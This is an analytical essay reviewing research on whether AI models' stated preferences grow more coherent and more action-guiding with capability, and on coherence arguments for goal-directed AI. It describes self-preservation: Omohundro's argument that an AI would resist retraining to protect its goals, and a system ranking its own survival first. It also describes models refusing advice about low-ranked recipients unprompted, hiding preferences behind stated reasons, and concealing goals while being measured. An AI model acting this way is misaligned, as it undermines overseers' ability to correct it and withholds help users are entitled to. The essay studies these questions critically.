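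GPT-5.4 mini scores higher than the larger standard model, with or without reasoning. Two much weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B at 60.0 percent and Ministral 3B at 58.2 percent, score about the same as the standard model with reasoning on. The researchers conclude that coherence does not appear to emerge from capability.

They also acknowledge that distillation complicates the comparison by size, because the score of a small model trained on a large one's answers doesn't show what a model of that size would develop by itself. They speculate that distillation makes small models more coherent than their teachers. That would help explain why mini does so well, but not why nano scores 25.3 percent.

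All three GPT-5.4 models also belong to one generation, so comparing them can't show how coherence changes between generations. A better test would give the same ladders to several generations of one developer's models.

### What a failing curve looks like

The ladders do solve one problem with the older measures, on which a weak model may look incoherent because it misreads the question. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, models picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. Across the 15 configurations with both scores, accuracy on these comparisons correlates at only 0.15 with strict monotonicity. Most failures therefore can't come from misjudging which version is better. They appear when a model has to weigh a version against something unrelated.

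But the measure is harsh. A curve has six places where it can drop, and one drop anywhere makes it fail. If each step has an independent probability q of producing a drop, the share of curves that pass is

(1 − q)⁶.

A q of 8.3 percent gives the reported average of 59.5 percent. Opus 4.6's score of 80 percent corresponds to a q of 3.6 percent, and GPT-5.4 nano's score without reasoning corresponds to a q of about 20 percent. All of these models put most steps in the right order, and the differences between their scores look large partly because the formula raises the per-step success rate to the sixth power.

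The researchers anticipated this objection and also measured how closely each curve follows the best-fitting curve that never changes direction. The fit averages 0.93, where 1 is perfect. If the curves that pass have a perfect fit, the ones that fail must average about 0.83. The failing example above, with its single drop from 1 to 0.5, has a fit of 0.90. So a typical failing curve probably fits a little worse than that example, but it still mostly rises.

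A drop from 1 to 0.5 is also milder than the cycle with the generators. The researchers used a temperature of 0, so a rate of 0.5 will usually mean that the model chose the ladder's option in one order and the other statement when the order changed. The model no longer has a clear preference, and its answer depends on position, which could be indifference or confusion. Strict monotonicity counts this the same as a drop from 1 to 0, which is a true reversal.

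GLM-4.5 Base, a model with no post-training, has the lowest score, 10.1 percent. The researchers read its choice probabilities directly instead of collecting letters. Probabilities such as 0.612 and 0.609 almost never tie, so a small fluctuation that would have left a letter unchanged makes the curve fail. The model's fit is 0.964, one of the best in the study. A model with no post-training might be less coherent, but this low score is weak evidence of that.

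### The advantage of a flat curve

Strict monotonicity penalizes small wobbles too heavily, and it also passes models that ignore the ladder. A model that always chooses the generator, whether or not it works, has seven rates of 1 and passes, as does a model that never chooses it. In the researchers' chart of average curves, the curves for both versions of Opus 4.6 are notably flat, and the version with reasoning has the highest score of any model.

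The table gives a lower bound on how much this helps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passes on 80.1 percent of curves but has a detectable trend on only 58.0 percent. Even if every curve with a trend passed, 22.1 percent of all its curves must have passed without one, which is more than a quarter of its passes. For GLM-4.5-Hybrid without reasoning, which scores almost as high, the same calculation gives a minimum of less than half a percent.

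Across all 16 configurations, strict monotonicity correlates negatively with the share of curves that have a trend (−0.54), so the models whose choices respond most reliably to the ladder tend to fail the test more often.

A flat curve can be reasonable. Any generator is better than an asteroid strike, for example, and an agent with strong priorities will have many comparisons like this. But flat curves don't test whether the model's preferences follow the steps. A more informative measure would count only the curves where a model rejects the option at the bottom of the ladder and accepts it at the top, and would weight each drop by its size. The researchers should be able to calculate this from the responses they already have.

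They also found large differences between subjects. When models answer without reasoning, average monotonicity is 68 percent on outcomes about life and species, 40 percent on religion and 38 percent on personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which would be greater about religion than about saving lives. This is a reasonable guess, but the 100 ladders include only four about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so the religion result could be due to a peculiarity of that one ladder.

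So the ladders are good evidence that low cycle probabilities made models' preferences look more coherent than they are. Cycle counts come mostly from outcomes far apart in value, while the ladders concentrate on small differences, where contradictions are easier to find. The study is weaker evidence against coherence rising with capability, because its ranking of models depends so much on wobbles and flat curves.

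### What reasoning adds

Reasoning raises strict monotonicity in five of the six models in the table. With reasoning, Nano gains 32.9 percentage points and overtakes the standard model run without it. The researchers infer that reasoning matters more than scale.

That inference depends almost entirely on GPT-5.4. Its three sizes gain 23 points on average, while the other three models lose about 1 point on average because GLM-4.5-Hybrid falls by 8.8. The researchers warn that the pattern may be specific to how OpenAI trained GPT-5.4.

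Some of the gain in monotonicity may also come from flatter curves, since the share of curves with a detectable trend falls in all six models when they reason. This fall is more than half as large as the gain for the mini and standard models but less than a third as large for nano, so nano's improvement is probably mostly real.

If reasoning makes a model's choices fit together better, any part of the older trend that came from the spread of reasoning models can't continue for long, because developers can't repeat that gain once every leading model reasons before it answers. Longer or better reasoning may bring further gains, but a study of errors suggests that length alone doesn't help much.

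### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how very capable systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be what they call a "hot mess" and do something different and pointless on each attempt.

They gave a model the same task many times and split its total error into two parts:

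error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

The tasks included two multiple-choice exams (GPQA and MMLU), fixing reported bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-related attitudes such as the wish to survive. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. They did this work in the summer of 2025, so none of these models is close to today's frontier.

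Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size mainly on Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy.

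They found a clearer rise in an artificial task, in which they trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. They interpret this as networks learning the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

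Error incoherence can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04, so variance makes up 20 percent of its total error of 0.20. A stronger model has 0.02 of each, so variance makes up 50 percent of its total error of 0.04. The stronger model has half the variance, but its error incoherence is two and a half times as high.

With a single pass-or-fail test, this happens automatically. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the model passes with probability p. With squared error, which Hägele and colleagues use for SWE-bench, the total error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The share due to variance is then

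p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

If a model improves from passing 20 percent of the time to passing 80 percent, its error incoherence also rises from 20 to 80 percent. The variance is 0.16 before and after. (The main measure for the exams uses a different formula, so the match there need not be exact.)

### The dispute over the headline

The original abstract stressed that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. The LessWrong writer RobertM objects, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. He points to Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, which the researchers also tested. Its error incoherence falls with size on four of five groups of questions and rises slightly on the hardest. He thinks the rising slopes for Qwen3 are noise.

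RobertM first wrote "almost every experiment" and softened this after a commenter challenged him. The count depends on what qualifies as an experiment. Hägele and colleagues highlight three comparisons between intelligence and incoherence. Incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of them, the artificial task and a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations, famous humans and AI models by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. Only the third has language models answering exam questions, and its results are mixed. RobertM has the stronger argument, because a forecast about language models should give far more weight to what models did on exams than to people's impressions of coherence.

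His other complaint is about the word "incoherence". A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent, and a system that almost never errs could count as highly incoherent if its rare errors were random. One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

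A commenter defended the paper's relevance by arguing that a capable system pursuing the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, so mostly scattered errors are some evidence against such a goal. RobertM answered that a system hiding its goal would look harmless while anyone was measuring it. Both points hold, because scattered errors on an exam make it less likely that the model is consistently aiming at a wrong answer there but reveal little about goals that the exam gives it no reason to pursue.

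### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that variance makes up more of the error on questions where models reason longer or take more actions. This held for every task and frontier model they tested. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the result. To control for it, they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one.

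*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer attempts end in more varied answers. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could support any of them. The added variety would then come from the question and would appear with any model.

Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models to reason more, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused incoherence, incoherence should have risen. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model has got lost.

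This also removes most of the apparent conflict with the ladders, where reasoning helped GPT-5.4. Letting a model reason can make its answers more consistent even if its longest attempts are its least consistent ones. But a forced choice ends after one letter, while an agent's early mistakes affect everything it does later. Averaging many attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number, as the researchers confirmed with o4-mini, but it can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted. Coherence on a questionnaire could therefore keep rising while behaviour on long tasks stayed erratic.

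### A trend that turned around

Earlier trends in model behaviour have reversed as models grew. In 2022, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One prize-winning task, hindsight neglect, tested whether a model could judge a bet by its odds when the result went against them. Larger models more often judged the bet by its result. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly.

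Someone who had extended the 2022 curve would have predicted the opposite. The rise in error incoherence on hard questions could reverse in the same way. Questions that are hard for a model with 32 billion parameters may be easy for a much stronger one, and error incoherence falls with size on easy questions. The rise in preference coherence is more intuitive, but that doesn't make it less likely to reverse.

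The studies also disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they use "coherence" to mean different things. For each measure, the last column of this table describes a simple system that would score well without having any values.

| Study | What "coherence" means | Trend | What could do well without values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Few cycles, lopsided choices, and a good fit to one utility model | Rises with MMLU score | Always choosing the alphabetically first description |
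| Wang and colleagues | Few cycles and strong preferences among tasks the model then carries out | Rises with the Intelligence Index | Always choosing the alphabetically first task |
| Chawla and colleagues | Choice rates that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity | Rises with parameter count, less clearly on moral dilemmas | Choosing by coin flip |
| Buchanan and Foster | Choices between two portfolios that a worse third one doesn't affect | No steady rise; a weak model scores highest | Choosing by coin flip |
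| *Incoherent Values?* | Improving an option never makes the model choose it less often | No steady rise with size | Ignoring the improvements |
| Hägele and colleagues | Errors that repeat from one attempt to the next | Rises with size on easy questions, level or falling on the hardest | Always giving the same wrong answer |

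## Whether stated preferences guide action more in stronger models

A model could do well on all of these measures and never act on its preferences. Its stated preferences help forecast harm only if they guide what it does when it isn't being asked about them. A forecast about stronger models also requires that link to hold or grow as capability rises. The utility maximization score doesn't test the link, because it only compares a model's answers with each other. Several teams tested the link in 2026, but hardly anyone has checked whether it grows with capability.

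### Donation advice and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had five frontier models choose between two possible recipients of donations at a time, covering all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients. They also had each model rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. For every model, this ranking closely matched the one from its pairwise choices, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

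The same preferences also appeared in separate conversations. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the model's advice matched its preferences almost perfectly (0.94 to 0.98). When the models divided $100,000 among recipients, they gave more to the ones they preferred (0.80 to 0.91). All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they had ranked low (0.57 to 0.83), although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

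This matters to anyone who asks a model for advice. But asking which recipient a model prefers is close to asking which one deserves a donation. A model trained on favorable text about an organization could favor it in both answers, without one answer causing the other. To reduce refusals, the researchers also told the models that the decision was subjective, which they acknowledge may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

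Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, to test whether preferences affect effort. The prompt said that the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named recipient. Two models answered more accurately when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one tended to answer less accurately, and two showed no relationship. The researchers had decided in advance to count two models out of five as weak evidence. Even in the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9 to 89.5 percent, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

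That model also refused more often when the money would go to recipients it ranked low. In those cases it was more likely to explain that answering would be cheating, so its stated reasons could hide the influence of a preference.

On longer tasks, the researchers found no effect. They had each model attempt 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench on behalf of its five favourite and five least favourite recipients. With five attempts per task for each recipient, each model made 1,325 GAIA runs and 400 Cybench runs for each group. If the runs are independent, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is up to about 4 percentage points for GAIA and 7 for Cybench. An effect as small as the one on BoolQ would not be detectable.

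These data can't show whether stated preferences guide action more in stronger models. Slama and colleagues don't name the five models, so nobody else can place them on a capability index. They leave the question of whether preference-driven action increases with scale to future research.

### A prize the model prefers

The incentive experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests effort more thoroughly. Seven models, including the small Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger Kimi K2.5, wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. The models were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. That outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models then judged which of two pieces was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

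The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. In the rest, they chose the work done for the preferred prize 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent. That work had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The judges could tell when work was better. When the researchers added an explicit plea for maximum effort, the work won 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 percent.

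Work done for highly ranked prizes was also no better than work done with no prize on offer, even when the prize was a thousand lives. This comparison matters because many of the low-ranked prizes were still good. A model may rank saving one person far below saving a thousand and still think one life worth an effort. Larger gaps in utility between the two prizes didn't reliably help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

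The researchers didn't compare stronger models with weaker ones. Each model has only about 550 comparisons without a tie, so the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If the preferred prize had won 50 percent of the time in the weakest model and 54 percent in the strongest, the experiment could easily have missed the difference. The results do make a steep rise within this group unlikely.

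### What a null result means

The researchers conclude that these preferences don't act as incentives, and that undesirable ones are therefore "not necessarily a safety concern". On this reading, a model answers questions about outcomes consistently, but the preferences it states don't affect how hard it works. Preference coherence could then rise to 100 percent without making a model any more likely to pursue what it ranks highest.

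The other reading is that the models do care about the outcomes, but the incentive was too weak or they didn't believe it was real. A language model has little reason to think that a sponsor will save a thousand people because of its essay.

A rough calculation shows how much disbelief it would take. Suppose that a model either makes an extra effort or doesn't, and that the effort raises its chance of winning by 27 percentage points, the advantage that the plea for effort produced. The average utility gap between the two prizes was about 2.2, so the better prize makes the effort worth 0.27 × 2.2 ≈ 0.59 more. If the model would make the effort half the time for the worse prize, and the random variation in Thurstone's formula is 1, it will make the effort Φ(0.59), or 72 percent, of the time for the better one. The judges should then prefer the work done for the better prize in

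0.5 + (0.72 − 0.50) × 0.27 ≈ 0.56

of the comparisons. The experiment rules that out. But if the model thinks that there is only a 50 percent chance the offer is real, the prediction falls to about 53 percent, which is just inside the confidence interval. Moderate scepticism would therefore be enough to explain the result. (With less random variation, the predicted effect would be larger, and it would take more scepticism to hide it.)

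The data are harder to reconcile with a system that cares only about the prize. Such a system loses nothing by writing better, so it should make the effort whenever it has any chance of winning, unless it has a reason to hide what it wants.

The text about the prize can affect the quality of the models' work. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5 percent of the time against work done with no prize, even after the researchers removed the refusals. But this doesn't show that the models believed the offer. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and harmful wording may trigger that reluctance whether or not the models believe the sponsor exists.

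Slama and colleagues also suggest that training for helpfulness may override preferences when a task is framed as helping a user. If so, the preferences could still emerge in ambiguous situations, or in a model with weaker helpfulness training. If the preferences are instead shallow associations, their effect on behaviour may stay small, though the researchers don't rule out that it grows with scale.

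Researchers could separate these readings by making the offer credible. For example, they could promise a small real donation that the model can verify with a web search, and separately ask the model how likely the payment is. If a model is confident that the money will arrive and still works no harder for a cause it prefers, disbelief can't explain the lack of extra effort.

### Medical decisions

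A preference can affect which action a model chooses, as well as how much effort it makes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with diagnoses. In each case, a model estimates the probability p that a patient has a disease. Separately, it diagnoses the disease, rules it out or defers the decision.

The researchers assume that a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral each have a cost. The expected costs of the three actions are

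- diagnosing the disease: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed disease
- deferring: cost of a deferral.

Suppose the probability of disease, p, is 0.3, and the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If the penalty for a missed disease is 4, the expected penalties are 0.7 for diagnosing the disease, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the penalty for a missed disease is only 1, the expected penalty for ruling it out falls to 0.3, and the model should do that instead. Researchers can therefore work backwards from many decisions to the penalties that best explain them. They can also ask the model what penalties it would use and check how often its decisions match its answer.

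| Model | Agrees with fitted costs | Agrees with costs it reports | Agrees with fitted costs when the prompt includes its own estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

Choosing at random would give 33 percent agreement. The fitted costs do much better than that, so the decisions have some internal coherence. The costs models report do worse than the fitted costs in every row, and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning they do worse than chance. Someone who relied on that model's stated priorities would often mispredict its diagnoses.

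The first column probably makes the models look better than they are. With the plain prompt, some of them almost always deferred in some of the four medical domains, and a model that always defers agrees perfectly with a low cost of deferral. Flat curves have the same advantage on strict monotonicity.

Yamin and colleagues tested three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning. That is too few to estimate a trend with capability, and the results show no obvious one. Llama 4 Scout, probably the weakest of the three, has the least coherent decisions but the second-best agreement between its decisions and its reported costs. More reasoning made GPT-5 much better at reporting its priorities but somewhat less coherent under the plain prompt. That comparison varies reasoning effort, so it is weak evidence about what a more capable model would do.

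### Predicting moves in games

Decisions are harder to predict when they depend on what someone else will do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas with different priorities, such as their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. Each persona answered 15 standard tests of such preferences and played three games in which private and shared interests conflict. One was a common-pool resource game, in which players draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust.

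The researchers fitted two things to each set of choices: what a player values, and how imperfectly it acts on those values. The second part includes short-sightedness. A player values an action at

immediate gain + δ × value of what follows,

where δ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that taking more from the shared resource gains a player 3 now and costs it 5 later. With δ = 1 the action is worth −2, and the player should hold back. With δ = 0.5 it is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the player should take more, although it values the outcomes exactly as before. Without this correction, a researcher might mistake a short-sighted player for a greedy one. The model also allows for habits, such as repeating the previous move, and for occasional random choices.

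Preferences fitted to the standard tests did not consistently predict what the players did in the games, but those fitted to one game predicted choices in the others to some extent. Abels and colleagues therefore think that play reveals something about a language model's decisions that the tests may miss.

This makes the null results less reassuring for a forecaster. Questionnaires may fail to predict behaviour because no stable preferences guide it, or because the questionnaires measure the wrong preferences. The transfer between games supports the second explanation, at least for these games. If that explanation is right, rising coherence on questionnaires would be poor evidence, in either direction, about the preferences that guide behaviour.

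The preferences in this experiment came from assigned personas, so the results show how well a model carries a role from a questionnaire into a game. They may not apply to preferences a model states without a persona. The study's main conclusions include differences between language models, but not a trend with capability.

### Doing the chosen task

Among these studies, only Wang and colleagues report slopes, and their models had to do the task they chose. One slope is the rise in tedium aversion, the tendency to pick the shorter of two jobs more often when the work is tedious than when it is creative. Each model made 900 such choices, and job lengths for most kinds of work ranged from 5 or 10 items up to 80 or 160.

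The correlation with the Intelligence Index is 0.83 for the nine models that always reason and 0.58 for the nine that never do. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.37 to 0.96 and from −0.14 to 0.90. The second interval includes zero, and the two overlap too much to show that reasoning affects the correlation. Other measures of capability also give positive correlations, from 0.50 to 0.90 for the reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the others.

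Among the reasoning models, the stronger ones choose shorter tedious jobs and longer creative ones. A general preference for writing less can't explain this, since it would shorten both. Among the models that don't reason, the stronger ones differ mainly in choosing shorter tedious jobs.

Wang and colleagues also gave each model 20 sessions of free time, with a terminal, web access and a way to end the session early. Stronger models made more tool calls (r = 0.65), used more of their ten turns (0.66) and covered more topics (0.56). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Stronger models also wrote longer essays when they could choose the topic, though this correlation was weaker (0.43, p = 0.06).

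Competence explains some of this. Weak models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and quit early, so they would have done less whatever their preferences. An invitation to do anything also differs from a task that conflicts with the model's preferences.

A link between free behaviour and choice does appear in another part of the study. Wang and colleagues took essays that models had written freely and had Llama 3.3 70B turn them into 20 questions that might prompt similar essays. Nearly every model preferred these to all nine categories of real questions from Quora. What models write when left alone thus predicts what they choose to answer. (A language model wrote the 20 questions and people wrote the other 180, so part of the preference could be for the style.)

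These results show that behaviour changes with capability when choices have consequences, which makes it harder to dismiss preferences as mere survey answers. But none of them compares what a model says it would choose with what it then does, so they don't show that stated preferences guide behaviour more closely in stronger models. They also don't show how a model behaves when a user simply assigns it a tedious job, which is the usual situation.

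### Measuring the slope

Wang and colleagues' 20 models would be a good set for testing whether stated preferences match choices more closely in stronger models. Researchers could show each model the same pairs of questions, ask only which it would prefer to answer, and compare its replies with the choices it made when it had to write the answer. They could then plot the agreement against capability, which would give forecasters the trend they need. To study effort, they could run the writing competition on more models, with enough comparisons to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

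The curve would need one correction. Random noise in a questionnaire weakens its correlation with anything else, so the link will seem to grow if the questionnaire merely becomes less noisy. If the behaviour itself is measured without error, the standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that isn't noise. Suppose that the true correlation between stated preferences and behaviour is 0.6 in every model. If reliability rises from 0.5 in weak models to 0.9 in strong ones, the observed correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.57, even though preferences guide behaviour no more than before. Researchers can estimate reliability by giving each model the questionnaire twice, in different wordings, and should report the corrected slope next to the raw one.

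## Whether more coherence means more danger

If stated preferences guide what stronger models do, the danger depends on what those models prefer. A system that ranks its own survival first can be as coherent as one that ranks human lives first.

GPT-4o shows how odd the content of a coherent ranking can be. From its choices, Mazeika and colleagues worked out that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny favouring any country when someone asks it directly. For each country, they fitted the curve

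U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, and a and b are the numbers that best reproduce the choices. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of (the gap between their b values)/a. A gap of 2.3a gives ten to one, while half that gap gives only about three to one, so the ratio magnifies what may be a modest difference in utility. Still, presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted any such difference, and a more coherent model would apply it more reliably.

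### The argument from exploitation

The idea that coherence brings danger is older than today's language models. An agent with circular preferences loses money, like the traveller who pays ten dollars to get back the ticket she started with. A capable agent should notice and stop such losses, and developers have good reason to drop a system that doesn't. According to this argument, an agent can be safe from needless losses only if it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so sufficiently capable agents will act as if they maximized expected utility.

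In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He also thought that almost all of them would protect their utility functions from modification. Suppose someone offers the traveller a pill that would make her love Amsterdam and lose interest in Cardiff. She judges the pill by her present preferences, foresees that she would spend her holidays in Amsterdam, and refuses it. An AI system that judged a proposed retraining in the same way would have a reason to resist it.

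### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah objected that saying an agent "maximizes expected utility" rules out no behavior. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he defines a utility function U(h, a) for an arbitrary agent, where h is everything that has happened so far. U equals 1 if a is the action the agent would take after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 at every step and any other agent would get less, so it maximizes U perfectly. This works even for a robot that only twitches, or an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither has a goal in the ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit either of them.

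The construction depends on attaching utilities to whole histories. Suppose a shopper pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. She may have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. If so, she got what she wanted for three pence, even though her trades look like a money pump.

A language model's circular answers to a questionnaire can't be explained this way. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes in advance and sampled each answer independently, so there were no earlier trades that the model's preferences could depend on. A utility function over 500 fixed outcomes can fail to fit the answers, and for weak models it often does. Shah's objection therefore applies to inferring from a good fit that a model pursues a goal, but it doesn't make the rise in held-out accuracy meaningless.

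Shah thinks this step needs other evidence, such as facts about what people are likely to build. He also points out that Omohundro starts from systems that already have goals, so his argument can't show that a system has any. Shah makes an exception for agents that maximize a utility function they represent explicitly. He would usually expect them to be goal-directed, because such a function has to be relatively simple. The probes trained on models' activations don't establish that a model is such an agent, because they don't show that it uses the utilities to choose.

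*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's logic but claims he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely even if it rules out no behaviour.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it for finishing software tasks. A model that keeps editing a file and undoing the edit will get a low score, even though this behavior maximizes some utility function over histories. Training will then change the model until it stops doing this. Other defenders of the original argument have made this reply, and it is a serious one because developers do reward models for results. But defenders who make it also concede much of Shah's point, since the pressure towards goals comes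 from how developers grade the model and not from the axioms.

### Avoiding losses without maximizing

Critics have also questioned whether any theorem links needless losses to expected utility in the way the argument requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof starts from the axioms and does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they constrain the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also deals with needless losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

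Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend. Suppose the traveller can't compare Bangkok with Cardiff, but prefers Cardiff with a free breakfast to Cardiff without one. She has a ticket to Cardiff with breakfast. A seller offers to swap it for a ticket to Bangkok, and she may accept, since she has no preference between the two. He then offers to swap the Bangkok ticket for one to Cardiff without breakfast, and she may accept that too, in which case she has lost the breakfast and gained nothing.

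She can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up Cardiff with breakfast, she refuses plain Cardiff and goes to Bangkok. If she knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead and has no circular preferences, this rule protects her from every trick of this kind and never makes her act against a preference. She is safe from exploitation even though her preferences are still incomplete, which means she can't be an expected utility maximizer.

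Continuity has a similar problem, because violating it doesn't guarantee a loss. An agent that violates it might behave strangely, for example by paying a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of disaster and also paying a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance.

Defenders reply that some theorems of this kind do exist. For instance, if an agent has a price for every swap, and no series of swaps can drain its money, then its preferences are transitive. This is correct, but an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences, and transitivity alone is far from enough to make it an expected utility maximizer.

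It is also unclear how much a capable agent would gain by closing every loophole in its preferences. To exploit one, somebody has to know what the agent prefers, have the goods it wants and bother to make the trades. Most real exploitation relies on lies, threats or superior knowledge, and coherent preferences don't protect against those. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular decisions, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. Exact maximization also takes an impractical amount of computation once an agent describes the world in detail.

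We can still make the weaker claim that optimization pushes agents towards coherence in situations that they meet often and in which incoherence hurts their performance. Elsewhere, it may leave their preferences incomplete or circular.

### What the theory predicts about the curve

If the strong version of the exploitation argument is right, the 2025 curves show models in the early stages of becoming utility maximizers, and a forecaster should extrapolate the curves. If Shah is right, the curves reveal little about goals, and the forecaster should study how developers train their systems. The weaker claim implies that coherence should rise mainly where inconsistency reduces a model's reward, which researchers can test.

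The 2025 curves don't fit well with the prediction that pressure from exploitation makes preferences coherent, because developers don't train models by having them trade the items on the questionnaire. A model that prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a carbon tax, and a carbon tax to a parrot loses nothing by it. Consistency learned on other tasks may carry over to the questionnaire, but better comprehension would also explain the curves, without any pressure from exploitation.

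Mazeika and colleagues' results on delayed rewards fit the exploitation argument even less well. They had models choose between $1,000 now and anything from half to thirty times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. As models get stronger, a hyperbola describes their discounting better, and an exponential curve describes it worse. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of money that is n months away by

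1/(1 + kn),

where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. People also tend to discount this way, and it makes their plans unstable. With k = 1/12, an agent values $150 in a year's time at $75, so it would take $100 today instead. But if both payments are five years further away, it values the $100 at $16.67 and the $150 at $21.43, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. Five years later, it will change its mind, and a trader could charge it a fee for each switch. An exponential discounter would never change its mind in this way.

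The instability arises only if a model discounts afresh from each new date, and the experiment didn't test whether models do this. The main analysis also leaves out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Even so, stronger models are moving towards the human curve, as we would expect if they learned their preferences from human writing. If pressure to avoid exploitation were behind the rise in coherence, they should be moving towards the exponential curve instead.

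Mazeika and colleagues instead think that stronger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbola falls more slowly than an exponential curve at long delays. If both curves halve the value of money over the first year, which for the hyperbola means k = 1/12, money five years away keeps a sixth of its value under the hyperbola and a thirty-second under the exponential. But the weight a model gives the future depends on k as well as on the shape of the curve.

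### What stronger models prefer

Theory can't establish which outcomes a coherent model will prefer, but Mazeika and colleagues measured some of these preferences. They scored each outcome by how much personal power it would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which relies on physical force, from non-coercive power. They correlated these scores with each model's utilities.

One test of how models rate changes to their values adds outcomes in which a preference has reversed. If a model rates a fall in global poverty 3 points above a kayak, for example, the new outcome is a future in which it prefers the kayak, and the severity of the reversal is 3. The test refits the utilities with these outcomes included and correlates the severity of each reversal with its utility. A lower correlation means the model is more averse to large changes in its values.

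| Measure | Change as MMLU score rises |
|---|---|
| Preference for coercive power | Falls, becoming strongly negative in larger models, with some exceptions |
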